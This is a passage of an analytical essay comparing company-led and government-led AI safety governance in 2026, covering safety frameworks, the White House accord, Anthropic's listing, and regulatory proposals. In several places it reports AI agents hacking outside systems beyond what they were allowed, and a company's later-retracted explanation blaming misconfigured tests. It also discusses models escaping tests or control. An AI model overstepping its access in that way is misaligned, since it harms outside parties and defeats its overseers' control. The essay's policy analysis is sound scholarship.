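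Leung assumes only that companies want to make money. A company that ignores a danger risks costly regulation, such as the blanket bans on some biotechnology products, so it has a reason to do in advance what a sensible regulator would demand. Customers and employees can put pressure on it too. It also needs working markets and a stable society, which a catastrophe could destroy.

Leung's most useful precedent comes from companies that make DNA to order. They voluntarily began screening orders for possible misuse, and screening became US policy a couple of years after most American suppliers were doing it. Leung wants AI companies to lead in the same way, in the early stages and under public scrutiny. She says companies can't pass laws and that independent organisations are often needed to check whether they keep their promises.

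### Knowledge, speed and reach since 2018

The claim about knowledge has held up best. For example, nobody outside Anthropic could have compiled its index of how much research Claude leads. But a company can have information and fail to act on it. The New York Times found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

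Governments also know more about AI than they did. Britain set up an AI Security Institute that tests frontier models, and Leung later became its chief technology officer. A reader who commented on Leung's talk wrote that regulators don't have to write detailed rules for each technology. They can require a company to show that it has taken suitable precautions, or make senior executives legally responsible for safety.

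Companies can act faster than legislatures. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work within weeks of discovering that their agents had broken into outside systems. But companies can withdraw a safety promise just as quickly, while a law that takes years to pass is also hard to repeal.

The argument that AI companies should lead because they operate across borders looks weaker than it did in 2018. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China, and in 2026 the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Even a company with customers in many countries may be unable to agree on a limit with a Chinese competitor.

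### Incentives in a race

Leung's claim about incentives was the most doubtful of her claims from the start. She said that some companies "really just don't" care about safety and can get away with it. An audience member asked why anyone should trust companies that had not fixed biased algorithms to handle larger problems. She replied that the pressure on them had probably been too weak, partly because people disagreed about how to measure bias. Incentives are even harder to rely on for preventing extinction, because customers can't punish a company afterwards.

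A company can also fear that AI will cause a catastrophe and still race to build it, as in the two-firm example. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said neither company was acting responsibly. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he thought Anthropic's leaders understood the danger but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology first. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, said developers continue because of "commercial incentives" and a belief that their rivals are less responsible.

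eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* explains that Coxon feared even a careful company would eventually accept more risk to avoid falling behind. He did not accuse Anthropic of already cutting corners. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", but the company had already revised an earlier promise about how it would act under pressure.

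### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions. It lists dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets a threshold for each. The company's staff test models during training and before release. If a model reaches a threshold, the company should have safeguards in place, such as filters on dangerous answers or stronger protection against theft. Senior executives then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. In OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

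Outside testing is mostly voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies still set the thresholds, run many of the tests and interpret the results.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to publish frameworks like these. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

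Anthropic had made a similar promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, which could have required it to pause even if its competitors carried on. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) describes what replaced it. Anthropic will consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It will also publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and will match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

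Anthropic's reason was that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, denied that this was a U-turn. But the change is hard to reconcile with the promise made in Seoul, which did not depend on competitors' actions. The new condition may also rarely apply, because the leading American companies are so close that each can plausibly say it isn't ahead.

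Dropping the promise may be better for a company than for the public. In the two-firm example with the smallest loss, a firm whose rival goes fast does better by going fast too, even though being careful would halve the risk of disaster. Anthropic could reply that in reality the other companies would be more careless if it were not at the frontier. That is possible, but the companies making this argument also profit from it.

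Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic's safety policy was inadequate from the start. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says Anthropic focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI. Criminals have already used Claude for fraud and attempts to write malware.

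### Trusts and foundations

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual corporate structures meant to stop investors from overruling the company's mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. An independent group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects a majority of the board. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the plan in 2023 as ceding control of the board to experts with only a limited financial stake in the company's success.

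The seven co-founders also keep 50.1% of the votes through a jointly owned company, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Anthropic Files for Nasdaq IPO*, so outside investors can't take control by buying shares. But the structure offers little protection if the founders and trustees themselves decide that Anthropic has to race. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence.

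At OpenAI, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business. Under an earlier version of this arrangement, the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep the company together without him. Trustees who tried to stop a training run at Anthropic might meet similar resistance, especially from employees whose wealth is tied to its shares.

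### Grades and costly choices

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety policies, governance, risk management and disclosures. In its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI received a C. Both got a D+ for existential safety. As eWeek points out, the grades don't certify any model as safe or unsafe. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it may grade harshly. Its low grades are therefore less convincing than the fact that it still ranked Anthropic first.

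Anthropic's choices offer another kind of evidence. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company something, including:

- delaying its model Mythos;
- filtering biological content very aggressively;
- refusing to sell to companies based in China;
- supporting California's Senate Bill 53;
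- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

He also mentioned Anthropic's dispute with the US military. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that the White House wanted the company to remove some restrictions on military use of its models, and that the two sides were still in court in November.

Calvin's list included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and abandoning the promise to pause. He also objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that Claude's hacking of outsiders was best understood as a result of misconfigured tests. The company later retracted that explanation. Zvi accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list had substantial downsides, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

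Anthropic has shown restraint mainly in deciding who may use its models, for what purposes and when, but Calvin's strongest complaints are about how fast Anthropic builds them. A company can turn away customers and delay products while still automating its own research, so restraint in sales is weak evidence that it would slow down recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI has also made some sacrifices. It shelved a model, and Altman said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was still pursuing growth. Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

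### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the US government made company-led management its official response to the summer's safety failures. Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

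The companies agreed to four layers of control. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies met administration officials on 3 December and set dates.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
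| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These are sensible measures. A board committee that received the reports might have connected OpenAI's scattered warnings before the Hugging Face attack. But although Trump called the accord "morally binding", no law requires the companies to follow it, and they face no penalty for breaking it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

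It would also be hard to say when a company had broken the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and the text specifies no single testing method. The companies will develop the standards themselves at regular meetings. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes this his main criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), saying the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

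Consumer law might provide some indirect enforcement. If a company told its customers that it had passed an audit that never took place, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could sue it for deception. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. But it could not sue a company for deception for openly withdrawing from the accord.

The signatories also said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That would follow the path of DNA screening, which companies began and the government then adopted. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". If the administration agrees with Sacks, the accord could delay the law we would expect from Leung's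 precedent.

### Companies that help write their own rules

An obvious objection to company leadership is that the companies have a stake in the rules. In autumn 2026 they were warning about AI while preparing to sell shares and trying to influence policy before the midterm elections. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again taking priority over present dangers, such as military AI that helps to kill people. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

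A company can easily call for regulation in general, so its position on particular bills is more informative. In 2024, Anthropic proposed changes to California's SB 1047 and said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but it never formally supported the bill, which the governor vetoed. A year later, it publicly backed SB 53, which requires companies to be open about their safety practices. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of resisting New York's RAISE Act and another proposal, the AEGIS Act. The center thinks Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

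Anthropic's own draft of a federal law, which leaked in 2026, does not fully fit either side's account. Zvi found it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but it would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure passing it would be better than doing nothing. Legislators should listen to companies because they know which rules are workable, but the draft is a good reason not to let them choose the rules.

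### Anthropic's listing and the "MisAnthropic" statement

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It was the largest initial public offering in history. These figures come from Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a reprint of a CBS News report. Anthropic expected a further $26 billion from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

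The day before, the Center for AI Safety published the "MisAnthropic" statement, signed by at least 80 researchers, executives and academics. The statement says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning that recursive self-improvement could escape human control while racing to build it first, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. The National reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

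Part of the accusation is easy to check. The change to the safety policy is public, and Anthropic's filing for the listing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the company presented this to investors as a potential competitive advantage. Its public warnings describe the same process as a danger. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

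The claim about lobbying is more debatable, given Anthropic's support for SB 53. The signatories also had not tested Anthropic's models. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and campaigners for a halt to superintelligence, but also Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI. Exame reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, another critic of Anthropic, found the text too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said some organisations privately agreed with it but feared that signing would harm their relationships or funding.

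Becoming a public company has mixed effects on safety. Securities law punishes false statements to investors, so Anthropic now has a stronger reason to be accurate about its risks. It also has many more shareholders who expect growth. The founders hold a majority of votes, so those shareholders can't force a change of policy, but a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and keep staff. The price could fall soon. In a study of 32 of the biggest listings, the financial firm Truist found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year.

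### The lack of a mandate

Even a company with perfect judgement would face the objection that nobody chose it. When a member of Leung's audience pointed out that AI companies are neither democratic nor representative, she answered, "I don't know." She suggested that one could accept less democracy in exchange for faster and better-designed rules, but she had no solution for giving people redress if the companies went wrong.

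One reader defended the companies in a comment on her talk, arguing that a big shipping firm deserves a large say in international port standards because it has expertise and its customers freely chose to hire it. This is a good reason to consult the firm, but it doesn't give the firm authority over people who never became its customers, and a disaster with advanced AI could kill people who had never used Claude or ChatGPT.

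In a CBS interview in November 2025, Amodei acknowledged that nobody had elected him or Altman to make these decisions, and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making them. That is partly why he calls for regulation. But under the White House accord, Anthropic still decides when its next model is safe enough to build.

Some opponents of regulation also distrust the alternatives. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, an opinion article published on the day of the listing, argues that Anthropic and its critics would both take power away from ordinary people, the company by keeping control itself and the critics by giving it to governments. In a democracy, however, voters can remove a government that manages AI badly, but they can't remove Anthropic's founders or the trustees who elect most of its board.

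## Should governments lead by regulating the companies?

Governments have powers that no AI company has. They can impose the same rule on every developer in their territory, make a company hand over information it would rather keep private, and forbid it to train or sell a model. Democratic governments also answer to voters.

A government's power to bind every company matters most when companies are racing. In the two-firm example with the smallest loss, a firm gains 15 by going fast if its rival is careful, and 12 if its rival is fast too. An expected penalty of more than 15 for going fast would make both firms careful without either having to trust the other. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed 30, or 30% of the prize. Few legislatures would set fines that high for companies worth a trillion dollars. The power to block a model is a stronger deterrent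 because a firm whose model is blocked loses the whole prize.

Some companies have wanted binding rules for years. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told a summit in November 2024 that safety testing had to become mandatory, though governments should be careful about how they required it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). Anthropic also argues on its website that testing under its own safety policy is not enough, because it relies on individual companies' decisions.

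### How the main designs work

Transparency duties are the lightest form of regulation. A developer must publish its safety framework, disclose its test results and report serious incidents to a public agency. The agency can punish a company for lying or staying silent, but it can't reject a bad safety plan. Companies can also meet the requirements without using them to make decisions. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate one for its own decisions. He doubts that legislators could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

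Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or runs a model above some threshold. It applies to an agency, shows that it has adequate security and safeguards, and accepts inspections. The agency can withdraw the licence if the developer breaks the conditions. Altman suggested licences to a US Senate committee in May 2023. That month, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their use, while weaker models would need neither licences nor audits. Licensing lets the state act before a dangerous model exists, but officials have to judge a model that nobody has trained yet.

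With mandatory testing, officials judge the model itself. The law lists the dangers to test for and sets a threshold for which models to test. The developer gives evaluators access, the evaluators report what they find, and the agency approves the model, asks for better safeguards or blocks it. If testing happens only before public release, the company may already have used the model internally for months. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could break out of a test or help build its successor.

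The government can also leave most of the work to private regulators, as Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

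Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a government agency and change their methods faster, but developers would prefer to hire a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage securities could likewise choose which credit-rating agency to hire, and many of the ratings were far too generous. The government therefore needs enough expertise of its own to recognise a lenient regulator before that leniency leads to a disaster.

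A 2026 proposal would avoid this competition by creating a single body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA and pay its fees. It writes detailed rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules and supervises FINRA. With an AI version, companies could not choose their regulator, but they would all still fund it.

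### Amodei's June essay

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, combines mandatory testing with the option of private evaluators. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic supported only transparency because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and detailed rules could have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind after Mythos Preview showed how good AI had become at finding software vulnerabilities.

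He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to fly. Qualified outsiders would test powerful AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release or reverse it. To prevent political abuse, this power would cover only those four dangers and come with safeguards against favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

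The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the draft rules that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's essay. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. The government would review the thresholds every year and eventually base them on capability instead of computing power.

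According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the proposal went well beyond what Trump had ordered a week earlier, which was voluntary testing with a role for intelligence agencies.

The comparison with aircraft fits the agency's powers better than its knowledge. Engineers understand why planes crash and can test for most of the causes, but nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system will escape human control. A grounded plane is also harmless, whereas a model that fails its tests still exists on the company's servers. Amodei accepted that governments might need harsher measures if AI became less like aircraft and more like nuclear material. He didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves", but less than six months later he was asking for stronger measures than he had first proposed.

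### OpenAI's positions

OpenAI's position has changed more often. In November 2025, it said that if AI developed like earlier technologies, ordinary laws would be enough, and most developers should face few new burdens and no "50-state patchwork". If superintelligence instead arrived at unprecedented speed, OpenAI said, ordinary regulation probably couldn't do much, and companies would need to work closely with the executive branches of several countries, for example to prevent bioterrorism.

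On this view, a company would avoid new binding rules in both futures, because the rules would be unnecessary in one and ineffective in the other. OpenAI wrote that accountability to public institutions should be the main aim, but did not say how those institutions could overrule a company that disagreed with them.

The attack on Hugging Face seems to have made this position harder to defend. On 9 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Both leading American companies now wanted a law, but they still disagreed about its contents.

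### The statements of 30 November

The two companies published new proposals within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Amodei said a law should contain five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

The main change since June is that the rules would cover training and internal use. Developers would have to assess the risks before starting to train a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that the pacing rule would also let the government stop a company from training or deploying a model that reached certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety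 and security".

The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company finishes model B, which is much more capable than model A. During the wait, B could not help develop model C, but model A and human researchers could continue working on it, and people would have time to study B. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait at most six. Because a company might try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, the agency would have to measure the total improvement since the last wait.

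Anthropic has started with a wait of only 14 days, which would allow 26 generations a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei is asking the government to impose a wait four to six times as long as his company's voluntary one. This illustrates why companies in a race might want a law.

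Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Unlike the summer pauses, this delay did not follow an incident, so it is somewhat better evidence that a company can slow down as a precaution. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also stopped general releases of new frontier models. But it had released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

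Altman and Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The two also argue that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models do.

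OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is about ten. Better models have lower scores. OpenAI will publish its scores over time, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders can't check them, and that OpenAI's chief scientist admitted they were hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

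According to Diario TI, the main disagreement is over who decides. Amodei wants the rules set by law, while OpenAI relies on standards that the companies agree among themselves, with no specific role for governments. OpenAI's statement doesn't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* quotes Altman as saying that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become. An agreement between companies would not give society a way to make that decision, and it could break antitrust law.

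OpenAI complains that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A public inspector with access to all the companies could tell OpenAI whether they do.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", a compromise between strict rules now and no rules. Governments would build the ability to regulate well but wait to use it until they knew more.

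Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI might arrive in the next ten years or so, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it. They also assume that it will eventually need some governance because of its military uses, and that governments take a long time to build the institutions for that. People who expect AI to go well and people who are moderately worried can both accept all of these assumptions.

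They reject strict precautionary rules because these could push development into countries with less oversight. A government that is uncertain about the risks also doesn't know what to restrict. Instead, they want it to:

- require companies to report on their most advanced systems;
- protect employees who report dangers;
- share information with allies;
- write legal definitions that officials can update quickly;
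- build the capacity to test models before release;
- publish voluntary standards for protecting models from theft.

The cost to taxpayers would be small. A thousand specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost $500 million, less than 0.002% of American GDP. Jones's calculations concern spending thousands of times larger, so doubts about spending on that scale are weak objections to hiring these specialists. Still, Winter and Bullock go too far in claiming that virtually anything a government does to improve the odds even marginally would be worth the cost. Some measures could cost far more than these salaries and achieve very little.

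It is harder to decide when to stop waiting and regulate. Amodei thought in June 2026 that the risks were already clear enough for binding rules, while Trump called the fears a hoax in September. A capable agency is of little use if the president never lets it act. Legislators could make this less likely by writing the conditions for action into law beforehand. For example, mandatory testing could begin automatically once a model scored above a set level on tests of hacking ability.

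### Can governments learn fast enough?

Critics of regulation argue that officials know too little and act too slowly. Amodei takes this seriously, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to control later. He adds that under a fixed list of safety requirements, companies can end up devoting 95% of their compliance effort to the ones that matter little.

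Colorado's experience supports the critics. The state passed a broad AI law in May 2024, postponed it twice, and replaced it with a much weaker one in May 2026 before the original took effect, according to lockestep1776's *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*. Over almost the same two years, the length of the software tasks that Anthropic's best model could complete grew from four minutes to twelve hours. Even Anthropic's June 2026 proposal needed major additions by November.

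Presidents can act faster than legislatures, but their successors can reverse what they do. President Biden required companies to tell the government when they trained models above a certain size. The Trump administration replaced many of Biden's AI orders with ones meant to speed up development (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*).

Governments can still learn a lot if they have access and specialists. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. A government could hire people with the same skills or license METR to do the work. Zvi writes that the companies have not given embedded evaluators everything an employee would see, partly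 to protect their intellectual property. A law could require companies to open their records to inspectors, and could punish any inspector who leaked them.

The slowest parts of regulating are passing laws and hiring experts. A legislature can therefore save time by setting the goals and powers once and letting an agency change the tests and thresholds. Karnofsky (2024) similarly argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so policymakers should encourage companies to try early safety practices and keep revising them.

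Regulating through an agency gives unelected officials more discretion. In the United States, Congress would have to grant that discretion explicitly, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law after a 2024 Supreme Court decision. The agency would also need a budget and staff before the first crisis. It could probably run useful tests within a year or two if it relied on existing groups such as METR, but it would struggle to build that expertise from scratch in the same time.

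### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers over frontier developers. The table compares the Act with the main laws in the United States and China.

| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties | Penalties and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter duties generally above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; power to restrict or withdraw a model |
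| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, send summaries of risks from internal use | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, with thresholds matched to California's | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
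| China, rules on generative AI | Services offered to the public | Security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion; labels on AI-generated content | Orders to correct or suspend a service |

Illinois passed a transparency law, SB 315, in early 2026 with Anthropic's support.

For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models would be $1.5 billion, while California could demand $1 million per violation. The European Commission has been able to use its powers over these models since August 2026. Under these laws, none of the American states in the table can block a model for being too dangerous.

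China controls what AI services show the public while also promoting the industry. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) also lists a Chinese safety framework and an action plan that address loss of control. The report comes from a group that includes Chinese technology companies and state institutions, so it is better evidence of official aims than of how well the rules work.

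Most of these laws largely leave out AI development inside companies, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. The EU largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and China's rules on generative AI exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. California requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, but it can't stop that use. This gap is the best argument for extending regulation to training and internal deployment, as Amodei now proposes.

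The most visible government actions against frontier developers in 2026, such as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic and Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, relied on powers other than the new AI laws. These actions show that governments can act quickly when they already have the authority, but they don't yet show whether the new laws make companies safer.

### Regulatory capture

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's plan would encourage regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that only the leading companies could afford the lawyers, so they would write the rules and keep everyone else out. He also objects that Amodei writes pages about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who could switch it off.

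That is not quite fair to Amodei, whose June essay proposed limits on the officials' power and warned against entrusting AI fully to either governments or companies. But the danger is real, because few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the developers or will later. For example, the US AI Safety Institute published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, and its director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. Her move shows how small the field is, though it doesn't mean the tests were biased.

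Companies can also capture policy by preventing rules, so a government that does not regulate may be serving them just as much as one that protects them from competitors. In May 2026, large technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for a federal standard that would override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

The 90-day wait in Amodei's plan would restrict Anthropic's own use of Claude for research, though it would also slow the competitors trying to catch up. Paying evaluators from taxes, publishing their findings and making officials wait before joining a company they have regulated would all reduce the risk of regulatory capture.

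Politicians could misuse the regulator too. In 2025, White House officials tested Anthropic's chatbot and others for what they called "woke AI", according to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*. Officials with the power to block models might use it against a company whose politics they disliked. Limiting the regulator to four dangers, as Amodei proposes, would help, especially if companies could appeal to a court and the regulator had to publish its reasons.

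### Small companies and open models

A start-up with ten employees can't hire a hundred compliance staff as a large company can, so the main proposals exempt small developers. Under Anthropic's draft, a company that trained a model above the threshold would have none of these duties if it had little revenue and spent less than $1 billion a year on research.

The exemption protects newcomers, but it could also cover a dangerous model, because training gets cheaper every year and a developer that gives its models away may have little revenue. Governments could instead exempt small companies from most of the paperwork but still test, at public expense, any model that might pass a danger threshold. Evaluators would have to test open-weight models before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards. This would be a real restriction on open developers. It seems justified when a model might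 help someone make biological weapons, for example, but not when it might make ordinary mistakes that users can correct.

### State laws and competition with China

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argues that state laws will slow American companies and help China. He cites 1,200 state bills on AI as a sign of "50 states going in 50 different directions". Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* replies that most bills never pass. Of the 1,136 proposed in 2025, 136 became law, and only 26 of those regulated private companies' use or development of AI.

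State laws still create some extra work. For incidents that both states cover, a company must meet New York's 72-hour deadline, so California's 15-day deadline no longer matters much. lockestep1776 objects that New York's legislators are in effect setting the rules for a company based in California. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, makes the libertarian case for a single federal law that overrides state laws, arguing that a patchwork is costly and confusing.

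These reasons support passing a federal law rather than having none. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a plan to block state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed blocking them again in a four-page outline. Zvi objected in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* that this would replace the Californian and New York laws on frontier AI with almost nothing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft in June would have blocked state laws for three years. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

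Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has a more general objection. He defends "permissionless innovation", in which companies can try new technologies by default and governments respond mainly to demonstrated harm. This policy is sensible where people can correct mistakes, as they can with much of AI. It fails for an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, because the first demonstrated harm could be the disaster.

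Amodei's waiting period raises a stronger worry about China than reporting duties do. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait equals a quarter to half of that lead, and it would apply to each major new model. The actual loss would be smaller, because human researchers and older models could keep working during the wait. China also regulates its own AI companies, some of which are close to the frontier, so regulation by itself doesn't decide who leads.

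### Governments that do not see the danger

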